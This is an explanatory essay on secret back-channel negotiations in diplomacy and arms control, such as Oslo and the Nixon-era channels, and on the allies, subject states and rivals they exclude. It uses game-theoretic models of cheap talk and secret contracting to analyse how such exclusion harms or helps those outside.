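# Secret bilateral talks in arms control and security negotiations, and the parties they leave out

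## What is a secret bilateral channel, and who is left out of it?

A back channel is a negotiation that two sides officially authorise and conduct in secret. It usually runs alongside a front channel, the acknowledged negotiation on the same matter, and sometimes replaces it. Governments have used back channels to end wars, to approach enemies they refused to recognise and to bargain over nuclear weapons, chiefly to keep opponents from mobilising before a deal was reached. The two sides are rarely the only ones with a stake in the result. An ally may depend on one of them for its defence, or the land under discussion may belong to a third country, and secrecy can keep these parties from knowing about the talks.

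The definition comes from Wanis-St. John's article *Back-Channel Negotiation* (2006), which came out of eight years of research on talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Israeli and Palestinian delegations negotiated openly from 1991 but agreed on nothing for two years. Early in 1993, Israel and the PLO began separate, secret talks near Oslo, bypassing the delegations then meeting in Washington. By August the Oslo negotiators had finished a Declaration of Principles and an exchange of recognition, and in September the two sides signed the Declaration in public.

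"Official" means that the negotiators can commit the people who sent them. Wanis-St. John found that negotiators in the Israeli–Palestinian back channels between 1993 and 2000 were closer to their leaders than the front-channel diplomats were, and had more freedom in what they could offer. Talks can also begin before they are official. South Africa's justice minister, Jacobus Coetsee, opened contact with the imprisoned Nelson Mandela in 1985 on his own initiative and told President P. W. Botha only afterwards. Botha then made the talks official by authorising them, but insisted that other cabinet members not be told at first.

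Describing talks as secret requires saying whom they are secret from. The philosopher Sissela Bok defined keeping a secret from someone as intentionally blocking that person from information about it, and Wanis-St. John (2016) builds his review of the research, *Back Channel Negotiation*, on that definition. The person kept in ignorance may be very close to the talks. Yossi Beilin, an Israeli minister who ran a secret drafting effort in 1994 and 1995, says he kept his foreign minister informed but not his prime minister. *Secret Diplomacy and the “Dirty Hand” Problem*, published by E-International Relations, uses "secret diplomacy" more loosely, for any international negotiation without public scrutiny. That definition is too wide for a study of exclusion because it would include talks hidden from the public but known to every interested government.

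### Secret talks, secret terms, secret agreements

Negotiators can hide that they are talking, what they are saying, or what they have agreed. At Oslo, the Israeli and PLO negotiators hid the talks and the bargaining, then published the Declaration of Principles.

In the 2025 diplomacy over Ukraine, by contrast, the public knew that American and Russian leaders had met in Alaska in August, but not what positions the two sides had taken. American leaders spoke of progress and predicted a summit between Russia and Ukraine, but the Kremlin soon ruled one out for the near term. In a talk summarised in the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program's *Secrecy and Mediation in the Russo‑Ukrainian War*, Mikhail Troitskiy calls such negotiations semi-secret, to distinguish them from fully covert ones, in which the parties conceal that they are talking.

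Troitskiy's distinction covers the negotiation but not the resulting agreement. In a 1988 book that Wanis-St. John reviews, the Israeli scholar Aharon Klieman described three kinds of outcome: a public agreement, a public agreement with a secret side deal, and an accord whose existence is secret. A side deal is an undertaking between some parties that they keep from others who are bound by the main agreement or rely on it. In August 1939, for example, the German foreign minister flew openly to Moscow and signed a public non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union, but a secret protocol to the pact divided eastern Europe into German and Soviet spheres of influence.

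What an excluded government can do depends on what is kept secret. If it knows talks are under way, it can ask questions, lobby or threaten, even if it never sees a draft, but it can do none of this about talks it has not heard of. If there is a hidden side deal, it may plan for years around a public text without knowing that the text is incomplete. In the strict sense, a back channel hides the existence of the talks from at least one party with a stake in them, whether or not the terms and the agreement also stay secret.

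### Where the back channel shades into other things

Most diplomacy is confidential without being a back channel. Governments announce that they are meeting, as the United States and China have done with their dialogue on AI, but keep the discussion private. Sa'eb Eraqat, who negotiated for the PLO in both front and back channels, told Wanis-St. John that he valued "off-media" talks because press pressure kills negotiations. But he objected to back channels, saying that the Israelis would use them to go to his colleague Ahmed Qurei' if they disliked what they had heard from Eraqat. An acknowledged meeting can also conceal a back channel. In 1995 Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, and the PLO chairman, Yasir Arafat, used their summits as cover for secret teams that moved between cities and hotels for nine months. People who followed the summits knew that the two sides were talking, but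 not that secret talks were producing the main concepts of the next agreement.

A hotline is a standing link for urgent messages between leaders. Washington and Moscow openly set one up in 1963 to prevent misunderstanding in a crisis, not to negotiate agreements. Hotline messages can still come close to private negotiation. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to discuss a ceasefire in a war between other countries.

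Track 2 talks are unofficial meetings of experts who cannot commit their governments. *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, from the United States Institute of Peace, quotes a definition of Track 1 as formal discussions, typically among high-level political and military leaders, about ceasefires, treaties and similar matters. Unofficial talks become a back channel once the participants receive a mandate. Beilin's drafting effort is a borderline case. Between September 1994 and October 1995, academics met in Stockholm under his direction and that of Mahmoud Abbas, then a senior PLO official, and drafted a framework for issues that the official talks had postponed, such as Jerusalem, refugees and final borders. Arafat and Peres knew of the work. Wanis-St. John treats it as a back channel, but if Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin did not know of it, as Beilin says, it is hard to say whom the Israeli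 participants could have committed. After Rabin's assassination in November 1995, neither side thought it feasible to publish the draft.

In small-group diplomacy, a few members of a larger forum go ahead without waiting for everyone. At the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit in Seoul, for example, more than thirty countries openly joined in fourteen separate statements. A subgroup becomes a back channel when the other members do not know it is meeting. In the last round of talks on the 1995 Israeli–Palestinian Interim Agreement, each delegation had about a hundred people, divided into working groups by issue. According to the Palestinian negotiator Hassan Asfour, smaller, secret groups had to bypass them "all the time".

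A secret treaty is an outcome, and negotiators can reach one through acknowledged talks as well as hidden ones. After the First World War, the Covenant of the League of Nations tried to abolish secret treaties by requiring members to register every treaty with the League's secretariat before it became binding. The rule could not cover unwritten understandings. Klieman's example of a back channel that preserves the status quo is the de facto non-belligerency between Israel and Jordan, which lasted for nearly twenty years before the 1967 war without a peace treaty. His definition of quiet diplomacy expressly includes such tacit arrangements.

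### What a newcomer needs to know about arms control

Many secret channels have dealt with arms control, whose procedures give some outsiders a say but not others. An arms control agreement caps or bans weapons. The New START treaty of 2010, for instance, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Verification is how each side checks that the other complies, using satellites, data exchanges and on-site inspectors. After leaders sign a treaty, it usually takes effect only once it is ratified at home, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting.

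Other states are involved in two ways. NATO's European members, Japan and South Korea rely on an American guarantee to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so a limit on those weapons affects their safety even though they don't sign the agreement. Others take part through multilateral forums such as the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, so a single member can hold up a negotiation.

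### The parties outside

An excluded party is anyone with a stake in the outcome whom the negotiators keep out of the talks. Its blocking power is its ability to prevent an agreement, refuse to carry it out, or undo it later. A spoiler is a party that uses this power to wreck a settlement it opposes. A country whose territory two others are dividing may be able to obstruct them, but it also has a claim to be heard, and it may object to its exclusion without wanting to wreck anything. Much of the research that Wanis-St. John reviews gives only a partial view of excluded parties, because it takes the negotiators' perspective and treats outsiders as audiences that make negotiators less willing to compromise and must therefore be kept out.

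The excluded parties closest to the negotiators are members of their own governments. Henry Kissinger, as President Nixon's national security adviser, hid his dealings with China and the Soviet Union from the secretary of state, and he sidelined the American ambassador in Paris while negotiating with North Vietnam there. Officials who are excluded this way lose control of a policy that is formally theirs. How much they can do about it depends on whether the agreement requires their cooperation. The Israeli army had no part in the first Oslo talks, and Asfour thought this was why it took a harder line in the next round, over withdrawal from Gaza and Jericho. An army that has to carry out a withdrawal can narrow it in many ways. A legislature's power is more formal. Mike Pompeo did not tell the senators considering his nomination as secretary of state in 2018 that he was engaged in secret diplomacy.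 The Gulf Times opinion article *Making a case for secret diplomacy* defends his silence, but the senators could have rejected his nomination over it.

Allies stand to lose protection, or their confidence in it. They can object publicly, refuse to host weapons or bases, or start to arm themselves. All of these hurt a country that still needs its protector, so an ally's blocking power tends to be real but awkward to use. According to E-International Relations, it would have been counterproductive for Washington to begin its secret contacts with Iran without weighing the reactions of close allies in the region. Many allies are also middle powers, states that have influence on security or on AI but lack the weight of the United States or China. They have a recurring fear of a condominium, in which two great powers jointly manage everyone else's affairs.

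A subject state is one whose territory, weapons or security others bargain over in its absence. It usually has the most to lose, but its power to block a deal varies widely. The 1939 protocol placed Estonia and Latvia in the Soviet sphere, and they could not prevent the Soviet Union from annexing them the next year. Ukraine had more of this power in 2025. According to the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program, an American envoy reportedly received a Russian idea for trading parts of occupied southern Ukraine for areas of the Donbas that Russia did not occupy. Kyiv showed some interest before the Russians withdrew the idea. Russia did not hold the land it wanted, so the exchange needed Ukraine's consent, which Moscow and Washington could not give on its behalf.

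Rivals may lose simply because an agreement succeeds. Hamas, the PLO's Islamist rival, took no part in any of these talks and had no legal means of stopping them, and it responded to the agreement on Gaza and Jericho with suicide attacks. Violence gave it a power to block agreements that many governments with treaty rights lack. A rival state can work through institutions instead. Iran complained that the United States had used its seat on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency to interfere in Iran's nuclear talks with the European Union in 2004 and 2005, although those talks were not secret.

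International bodies left out of a secret channel lose their role in the talks and their information about them. Wanis-St. John recounts that while Russia and the United States were leading a mediation between Armenia and Azerbaijan for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, Armenia's top national security official went to Baku and arranged a ceasefire directly. The organisation could hardly forbid the ceasefire. A body has more leverage when an agreement needs something from it, such as inspectors or a vote.

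Front channels exclude people too. In 1991 Israel agreed to join open talks only if the PLO and Palestinians from East Jerusalem stayed out of the negotiating team, and the Palestinians who did attend at first had to sit within Jordan's delegation. In the secret Oslo talks, Israel negotiated with the PLO without those delegates. A back channel should therefore be compared with the front channel that was actually available, which may also have excluded some parties.

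### Six questions to ask of each case

We can compare cases as different as a wartime bargain over borders and a private arrangement between companies by asking the same questions about each.

1. Whom did the negotiators leave out? Often the answer includes several kinds of party at once, with conflicting interests.
2. What did those parties know while the talks went on? They may have known of the meetings and not the terms, or have known nothing.
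3. Could they block the result, and at what cost to themselves?
4. When did they learn of it, and how? This moment is the disclosure, and it may come from the negotiators, from a leak or from espionage. The negotiators control the timing only when they do the telling.
5. What did they receive? It might be compensation, a guarantee, a place in later talks, or nothing.
6. What followed? The agreement may have held or collapsed, and the excluded party may have accepted it, fought it or made other arrangements for its safety. The hard part is deciding how much of that to attribute to the secrecy, since adversaries tend to choose back channels for disputes that were already difficult to settle.

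## Why do negotiators keep other parties out?

A government that negotiates in secret usually worries about several audiences. Opponents at home may organise against a deal before it is reached, and an ally that hears what is on offer may start to make other plans. Researchers have mostly studied the risk from domestic opponents in talks between enemies, so their explanations only partly apply to excluded allies.

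### What a leader cannot know in advance

According to Wanis-St. John, leaders use back channels because they are unsure of four things when they consider talking to an enemy: what they will lose by entering talks, what spoilers will do, what the other side really wants, and whether the talks will succeed.

Entering talks is politically risky because enemies set conditions first. In late 1998 and early 1999, Serbia and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia demanded ceasefires, and eventually the complete disarmament of the Kosovo rebels, before they would discuss autonomy. A government that meets rebels openly after such a demand seems to have dropped it, and may seem to have recognised them as well. A secret meeting avoids both problems. Israeli and PLO officials were meeting secretly by 1985, in years when Israeli law forbade such contact, and they discussed matters such as the return of dead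 soldiers' remains. In December 1992 Israel deported 415 Hamas activists, and the Palestinian delegation walked out of the Washington talks until April, but the secret Oslo talks began in January and continued without a break (Pruitt 2008, *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*).

Secrecy can keep spoilers, the people who would try to block an agreement, from learning about the talks until the agreement is finished. It also makes it harder for a negotiator to argue that public anger prevents him from making concessions, since the public does not know about the talks. By contrast, before the 2004 referendum on reuniting Cyprus, the Greek Cypriot president, Tassos Papadopoulos, publicly urged his voters to reject the plan. Wanis-St. John interprets this as a leader strengthening his own spoilers so that he would have less room to concede.

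Public statements are a poor guide to the other side's real interests because both sides open with maximal demands. In private, they can discuss a whole package without committing to any of it. A leader who runs a front channel and a back channel at once can also float different proposals in each and compare the replies, or stay rigid in the front channel to push the adversary into making serious offers in the back channel.

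Leaders dislike being seen to fail, particularly before an election. A back channel lets them find out whether a deal is possible before they publicly commit to it. The Camp David summit of July 2000 lacked this protection. American mediators were overconfident, and the summit's failure set off a political crisis for the Israeli government.

Wanis-St. John also raises the main objection to his own account. A leader who hides the talks cannot prepare the public for the result, and opponents who have been surprised by one finished agreement will watch for the next. After Oslo, Israel and the PLO kept returning to secret channels while opposition grew on both sides, which made further secrecy look more necessary. This suggests that secrecy manages spoilers best the first time it is used. However, Wanis-St. John bases his argument on a single peace process and offers it as a proposition for others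 to test. Opposition also grew for other reasons, including killings of civilians on both sides.

### What an audience does to a concession

Bargainers behave differently when people are watching. Jeffrey Rubin and Bert Brown, whose 1975 work Wanis-St. John reviews, wrote that negotiators have to make concessions to reach agreement, but that onlookers and opponents see a concession as a weakness, which invites more demands. The effect also appears outside diplomacy. Studies of labour bargaining in the 1960s described lead negotiators slipping away from their own teams to say which of their demands were real.

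Pruitt gives four reasons why talk becomes more flexible in a back channel, including the smaller audience and the smaller number of negotiators. Each member of a large delegation tends to speak for some group that benefits from the existing position, so somebody in the room will veto almost any concession. Two people can more easily decide which interests matter most and trade the rest. A NASA procurement officer told Pruitt about a deadlocked contract negotiation in which the two leads went out for coffee and agreed on a figure between their positions that the contractor thought he could persuade his people to accept.

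Small meetings are also more informal, and the participants may come to see each other as people they can work with. Finally, what they say there does not usually bind them. Negotiators in open talks are expected not to withdraw a concession they have offered, but in a back channel either side can drop an idea that does not lead to agreement. Pruitt notes that this last reason does not apply when the parties do all their negotiating in secret, as they did at Oslo, because no open stage follows in which to make the binding decisions.

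The best-known comparison comes from Jan Egeland, a Norwegian official who helped arrange the Oslo talks. He wrote that the delegations in Washington seemed to spend nearly all their time blaming one another, while those in Norway spent at least 90 per cent of their waking hours in real negotiation. Egeland was hardly a neutral judge, and his figures are impressions. The talks also differed in more than secrecy. Israel's chief delegate in Washington had very little freedom to discuss Palestinian self-determination, and only the Oslo talks included the PLO, which could commit the Palestinians. Some of the flexibility at Oslo may have come from who took part.

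A delegation member who vetoes a proposal may speak for people whose help the agreement will need, so the veto is not always an obstacle to work around. Pruitt himself warns against quick and narrow deals.

### Denial and go-betweens

Secret talks give leaders what Pruitt calls political cover. If news gets out, they can say that the reports are wrong or that nobody authorised the contact. Go-betweens make denial easier. Gerry Adams, who led Sinn Fein, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), communicated with the British government through John Hume, a moderate nationalist politician, and officials of the Irish Republic. Each person in this chain had ordinary reasons to talk to the next, so journalists could watch some of the meetings without realising that Adams and the British government were exchanging messages. Adams's public speeches stayed fierce throughout, and the IRA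 went on fighting.

Messages can change as they pass through a chain of intermediaries, especially hopeful ones. Pruitt's remedy is to verify them through a second channel. During the Oslo talks, Israel asked the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak, to check whether the PLO's negotiator was reflecting Arafat's views accurately. A second channel also serves as a backup. When a journalist exposed a link between British intelligence and Adams's lieutenant, Martin McGuinness, in 1993, other channels were still open.

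Evidence from another Irish channel complicates this advice. *Together in the middle* (2011) traces a secret link between the IRA and the British government over twenty years, using the private papers of the intermediary, Brendan Duddy. The short chain and single main channel seem to have helped in that case. The two sides had to keep the secret together whether or not the negotiations were progressing, which built a very limited trust. Both were also trying to get around opponents, so each had a reason to help the other manage them. The negotiators ended up pressing for movement within their own sides.

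This claim is stronger than Pruitt's because it makes exclusion itself a source of cooperation. But negotiators who grow close to each other may agree to more than their leaders can carry out, as Wanis-St. John thinks eventually happened between Israel and the PLO.

### Why believe something said in private?

Many theories of international politics imply that private statements should have little effect. Bils and Smith (2025), in *The logic of secret alliances*, set out the traditional reasoning for alliances. Enemies see the allies take on the burden of coordinating policy or supplying equipment, and conclude that they would fight for each other. A secret alliance looks odd on this view, because it cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. Similarly, in the standard theory of threats, a leader who backs down from a public threat suffers a political penalty at home, which political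 scientists call an audience cost. An opponent who knows this takes the public threat seriously, but a leader can abandon a private threat without that penalty.

Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, points out that the leader who receives a threat has a domestic audience too. Giving in to a public threat is humiliating, so the leader may risk a war that the issue does not justify. Yielding to a private threat avoids that humiliation. Although a private threat is less believable, it is easier to obey, and in Kurizaki's bargaining game it can be just as compelling as a fully credible public one. Kurizaki's example is the dispute over the boundary between Alaska and Canada.

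The argument assumes that both publics punish a leader who retreats, and that the leader can easily disguise the retreat or at least explain it in some other way. A government that quietly drops a legal claim may manage this, but one that pulls an army out of a province will have to give its voters a reason.

Survey experiments modestly support the older theory. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* asked American citizens how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis. Both kinds of threat raised their estimates, public threats slightly more. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, which surveyed 1,404 people in the United States, reports that citizens of a threatened country recognise that the other side's leader would face consequences for backing down, whether that leader is a democrat or a dictator. Both results are compatible with Kurizaki's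 argument, since he accepts that private threats carry less information. His argument is about whether the other side gives way, while the experiments measured the beliefs of citizens, who do not face a leader's risks when they answer a survey.

Evidence from a real crisis looks more favourable to private talk. More than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 show that private Soviet statements affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public ones did, although material actions mattered more than either. Katagiri and Min also warn that if talks start with the top leaders before officials have worked out the issues, they are less likely to stay private and the leaders are more likely to posture.

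Private promises are harder to make credible than threats. An adversary has every reason to discount a friendly assurance if the leader risks nothing by giving it. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that a secret assurance can be credible if the leader faces strong opposition at home, because the adversary could reveal it and leave the leader to be punished. The adversary can infer that a leader who accepts this risk, which he no longer controls, means what he says. Yarhi-Milo tests the idea on Nixon's secret assurances to China in 1972 and on Oslo. If she is right, the anger of those left out helps the negotiators, because the risk of provoking it makes the leader's assurances more credible.

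Her argument is hard to reconcile with Pruitt's, because a leader who can convincingly deny an assurance has given the adversary little leverage over him. The two may apply to different situations, since a message sent through three go-betweens is easier to disown than a promise made face to face. It is also unclear whether the adversary would carry out a threat of exposure that could ruin the one leader willing to make a deal. And secrecy may not be needed for reassurance. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, use a formal model to argue that states can reassure each other by keeping up a cooperative public narrative, which earlier theories had treated as uninformative because a hostile state could do the same without giving anything up.

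### Hiding a broken rule

Governments sometimes conceal that another country has broken a rule. Exposure normally helps a rule survive, because it lets others punish the violator and reassures those who comply that they will hear of any cheating. But it can also weaken a regime, meaning a set of international rules and the expectations around them. Governments that learn of widespread cheating may expect less disgrace if they cheat too. If the violation is a weapons programme, a neighbour that learns of it may arm in self-defence.

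Suppose a powerful state supports the rules and has better intelligence than anyone else. It should publish what it knows about a violation if publicity and pressure would make the violator stop, or if nobody would follow the violator's example. Silence makes sense when the violator will not stop and proof of the violation would lead others to copy it.

American handling of secret nuclear programmes fits this pattern quite well. In 1975 Washington found that South Korea was moving towards a bomb, and it expected pressure to work. It consulted potential suppliers, let officials talk to the press and threatened to cut aid, and in December 1976 Seoul suspended its formal weapons programme. American officials did not expect Brazil to yield, but they thought its neighbour Argentina was unlikely to start an arms race, and they did not hide what they knew.

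By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel possessed a nuclear weapon and saw no way to make it give the weapon up. American officials feared that publicity might lead Arab states to seek Soviet nuclear protection or discourage other countries from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which allows only five states to have nuclear weapons. "Public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself," Kissinger wrote that summer. After Prime Minister Golda Meir's visit in September, the two governments kept Israel's nuclear status quiet. Their secrecy excluded other governments that were deciding whether to give up nuclear weapons.

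Friendship cannot fully explain Washington's silence about Israel, because Washington also concealed what it knew about India and, before 1990, about Iraq, neither of them an ally. The Israeli case fits both friendship and the argument for silence. That argument also depends on other governments reacting to proof and not to rumour, since secrecy kept the Israeli arsenal unconfirmed but not unsuspected. Egypt's president had warned of a future Israeli bomb as early as 1960, and the *New York Times* reported on the arsenal in 1970.

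A more serious objection is that once governments realise the best-informed state sometimes hides violations, they can no longer take its silence as evidence that others are complying. Some may then arm against programmes that do not exist. The best-informed state cannot easily promise to publish everything, because it will be tempted to break that promise when publication would do the most damage.

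### One speaker, two listeners

Besides the risk that an excluded party would react badly, its presence can affect whether the negotiators tell each other the truth. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, study this with a small model in which one informed speaker faces two listeners. Cheap talk means statements that carry no direct reward or penalty, bind nobody and cannot be checked.

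Suppose a government has a rival and an ally, and only the government knows whether it is willing to trade away a weapon the ally relies on. The rival makes an offer if it believes the government will trade, and otherwise holds its position. The ally looks for protection elsewhere if it believes the government will trade, and otherwise stays close.

The government gains v1 in state 1 or v2 in state 2 if the rival believes the truth, and w1 or w2 if the ally does. Any of these numbers can be negative. The government gains 0 from a listener who believes the wrong state. In private talks, the rival can therefore trust what it hears only if v1 ≥ 0 and v2 ≥ 0, because if either were negative, the government would gain more in that state from a lie the rival believed. The same condition applies to w1 and w2 in private talks with the ally. A public statement reaches both listeners, so the conditions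 become v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0.

The table gives the government's gain from telling the truth in states 1 and 2 for two sets of numbers.

| Payoffs | Private talk with the rival | Private talk with the ally | Public talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = (3, 1), w = (−5, 1) | 3 and 1: credible | −5 and 1: not credible | −2 and 2: not credible |
| v = (3, −1), w = (−1, 3) | −1 in state 2: not credible | −1 in state 1: not credible | 2 and 2: credible |

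With the numbers in the first row, the government is honest with its rival only in private. If it announced publicly that it would trade, it would gain 3 from the rival's offer but lose 5 when the ally looked elsewhere, so it would do better to claim that it will never trade. The rival knows this and ignores the claim even when it is true. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, because one listener's presence ruins communication with the other. They mention treaty negotiations as an example, where full publicity might leave "only vacuous posturing". This is the clearest argument for keeping an ally out, and it depends on how much the government would lose from the ally's reaction. If the loss were 2 instead of 5, telling the truth in public would be worth 3 − 2 = 1 in state 1, and open talks would work. A government that could soften the ally's reaction in advance, say with a guarantee,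 might not need to exclude it.

Farrell and Gibbons also assume that private talk stays private. If the ally will stay close unless it hears of the offer, and the offer leaks with probability p, then telling the rival the truth in state 1 is worth 3 − 5p. Private talk therefore stops being credible once the chance of a leak exceeds 60 per cent.

In the second row, exclusion has the opposite effect. The government wants its rival to think it flexible and its ally to think it firm, whether or not either is true. Alone with either of them, it would say what suits it, so neither has reason to believe it. It cannot tell them different stories when it speaks to both at once. If it is firm, telling the truth gains it 3 with the ally and loses it 1 with the rival. If it is flexible, the gain is with the rival and the loss is with the ally. It therefore does better by telling the truth than by lying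 in both cases, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. A rival that wants honest answers from such a government should ask for the ally to be present.

In one model with two speaker types, a speaker who would be honest with each listener alone would also be honest with both together, because the speaker gains from honesty with each. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) finds a similar result in a more general model. McLean's *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008) shows that the result can fail with three types, when a speaker may be able to convey information in private but say nothing credible in public. Real negotiators have far more than two things to reveal, so the result does little to support openness in general. People do seem to respond to a second listener, however. In a laboratory experiment reported in Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple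 Audiences*, adding a second listener changed the communication between the speaker and the first.

The model leaves out reputation and any way of checking a claim, both of which can keep a speaker honest in private. Even without them, a government may prefer private talks for a less respectable reason, which is that it can gain by revealing nothing. Suppose, in the second row, that the rival already thinks the government flexible and the ally already thinks it firm. If the government reveals nothing, it gets 3 from whichever of them is right and 0 from the other, whereas telling the truth in public would bring only 2. Farrell and Gibbons expect such a speaker to refuse to speak in public but be willing to make meaningless statements in private.

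## How can a secret deal between two parties harm those outside it?

Two governments that negotiate without telling a third can harm it in four ways. They may settle their differences at its expense, or reach a worse agreement than they would have reached with its knowledge. The third government may also stop believing one government's earlier promises to it, and it may resent how the other two treated it even when it could accept the terms.

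### Costs, knowledge and resentment

Negotiators who weigh only their own gains will sign some agreements that do more harm than good. Suppose a deal is worth 3 to each of two governments, and an absent neighbour loses 10. The governments will sign it, even though all three would be better off if the neighbour paid the two a total of 7 to drop it. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) applies one theory to several cases, including the sale of a nuclear weapon to one of several competing nations. Each nation's loss depends on which rival gets the weapon, and neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to consider that loss.

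An openly negotiated deal can also shift burdens onto outsiders, but a neighbour that knows about the talks can make its offer of 7, or at least start to prepare. If it learns of the deal only after signature, the two governments may already have moved troops or given up weapons, which makes the deal harder to undo.

The absent party often knows things that the negotiators do not. People who live along a proposed ceasefire line know which roads and wells it would cut, and an ally's officers know what they could still defend with fewer missiles. Wanis-St. John reports Bok's view that secrecy shields decision-makers from criticism and distances them psychologically from the human effects of their decisions, so they may not notice what they are missing. Privacy may help negotiators talk more freely, as Pruitt argued, but it does not give them the information that excluded parties have.

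Nobody can measure how much a particular agreement suffered from the lack of an excluded ally's advice, because the advice was never given. It would not have been wholly reliable, since an ally that fears a withdrawal of weapons has good reason to exaggerate how much it needs them. A government can still get some of this advice by asking its ally in general terms, before the talks begin and without mentioning them, what the ally could not do without.

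Resentment at being left out is hard to separate from the other harms, because a government that dislikes the terms of a deal will usually complain about the secrecy as well. In experiments on courtroom procedure in the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker found that people thought a hearing was fairer when they could present their own case, whether or not they won. This finding may not apply to governments, whose leaders may act offended to obtain compensation. Still, a leader is in a weak position to defend an agreement at home if voters know that nobody consulted him.

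According to Wanis-St. John, Klieman warned that back channels foster mistrust if they leak. That mistrust may extend to a partner's other promises, because a government that discovers one hidden negotiation has learned something about what its partner is willing to do.

### How secret contracts can hurt the seller

Economists have studied this loss of trust in markets where one firm sells to several competitors. Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, consider a monopolist that supplies an ingredient to two rival firms. The monopolist would like to sell one firm just enough to keep the final price high, for a fee equal to the whole monopoly profit. The firm will refuse, because once it has paid, the monopolist can earn more by also selling to the rival, which lowers the price and leaves the first firm with a loss. The firm would accept if the monopolist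 made its offers public or signed an enforceable contract to supply nobody else.

Segal works through a numerical version, given here with rounder figures. The price is 24 minus the number of units sold, and production costs nothing. The supplier and the two firms together earn the most, 144, by selling 12 units at a price of 12. So the supplier offers each firm 6 units for a fee of 72. Once the first firm has accepted, the supplier and the second firm can earn more by trading 9 units instead of 6. The price falls to 9, and the second firm's sales bring in 81 instead of 72. The first firm, which paid 72, takes in only 54.

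Firms that foresee this will not pay 72. If each expects the other to receive 8 units, the supplier cannot gain by changing either contract, and each firm pays 64. The supplier ends up with 128 instead of 144, so its own secrecy costs it 16. Segal proves that a party never does better with private offers than it could with public ones, because its partners will accept only offers it would have no incentive to undercut.

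The proof assumes that a firm that receives an unexpected offer still believes the other firms received the expected ones. Segal and Whinston (2003), in *Robust Predictions for Bilateral Contracting with Externalities*, make no special assumptions about beliefs. They let the supplier offer a menu of contracts and choose from it later, and show that this alone limits the possible outcomes in a wide range of such games.

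McAfee and Schwartz (1994), in *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting*, show that promising each firm whatever terms another firm gets generally fails to solve the problem. The figures above suggest why. The first firm could insist on the second firm's contract, 9 units for 81, but then 18 units would reach the market, the price would fall to 6, and the firm would pay 81 for goods it could sell for only 54. It loses less by keeping its existing contract. McAfee and Schwartz suggest that suppliers may therefore fall back on cruder commitments, such as exclusive contracts, and that the same fear of secret deals could explain why franchise contracts are so uniform and change so little.

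Trade negotiators have a better answer to a similar problem. A later deal between two other governments may reduce the value of a tariff cut that a government has already won. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Multilateral Trade Negotiations, Bilateral Opportunism and the Rules of GATT*, find that two rules of the world trading system together protect governments outside such a deal. Under the non-discrimination rule, a member extends to all other members any tariff cut it gives to one. Under reciprocity, each side gives about as much market access as it receives. Governments cannot easily copy these rules in security negotiations, since a state that guarantees an ally's security can hardly offer the same guarantee to that ally's enemy.

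### An illustration: a guarantee and a side deal

The same reasoning applies to an alliance. Suppose, using invented figures, that A wants C to give up a weapons programme. C would lose 2 by doing so, and A would gain 5. In return, A offers a guarantee from which C gains 4 and A loses 1. A can also make a hidden side deal with C's rival, B, perhaps promising to keep its troops away from a certain border. A gains 1.5 from the side deal, which cuts the guarantee's value to C from 4 to 1.

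| What happens | A's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|
| C accepts, and A makes no side deal | 5 − 1 = 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| C accepts, and A makes the side deal | 5 − 1 + 1.5 = 5.5 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| C refuses, and A deals with B | 1.5 | 0 |

C has to decide without knowing whether A will make a side deal. If C puts the chance of one at p, the guarantee is worth 4(1 − p) + p to it on average. Restraint takes away 2, so C expects to gain 2 − 3p and accepts only if p is 2/3 or less. If p is 1/2, C expects to gain 0.5 and accepts, although it will lose 1 if A does make the deal.

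C may hope that B is not interested in a side deal, or that A has scruples. If C believes that A cares only about the payoffs in the table, it has no such hope, because the side deal adds 1.5 to A's total whether or not C accepts. C is then certain that A will make the deal, so it refuses, and A gets 1.5 from B instead of 4 from C. A government that never intended to deal with B gets the same refusal if C cannot tell that it is honest, and it does not get the 1.5 either.

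The risk of exposure can preserve the bargain between A and C. Suppose that C, on discovering the side deal, would withdraw other cooperation worth 3 to A. The side deal then benefits A only if the chance of discovery is below one half. C can therefore trust A's promise if it thinks its own spies or A's journalists would probably discover a side deal. A government with a reputation for perfect secrecy will find it harder to make such a promise credible.

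A can also tell C about the side deal beforehand and compensate it. The weakened guarantee is worth 1 to C, which is 1 less than C loses through restraint. If A gives up 1 to provide C with something else worth 1, C breaks even and A keeps 4.5, more than the 4 it would get by giving up the deal with B. C would prefer the original guarantee, which left it with a gain of 2. A also still has to convince C that there is no second, undisclosed side deal.

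Hart and Tirole's monopolist solves its problem by merging with one of the firms, because it then shares that firm's losses. An exclusive contract is a weaker solution because shipments are hard to monitor. The firm may be unable to tell how much its rival has received, and customers elsewhere might pass the goods on. An alliance with a joint command is like a partial merger. If C's officers work in the headquarters that would carry out the guarantee, A will find it harder to weaken the guarantee without their noticing.

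Hidden deals can benefit some outsiders. In the market example, consumers gain because the supplier breaks its promise to restrict sales and the price falls from 12 to 8. Similarly, two governments that plan to partition a neighbour must each worry about the other's separate arrangements, and the neighbour gains from their distrust.

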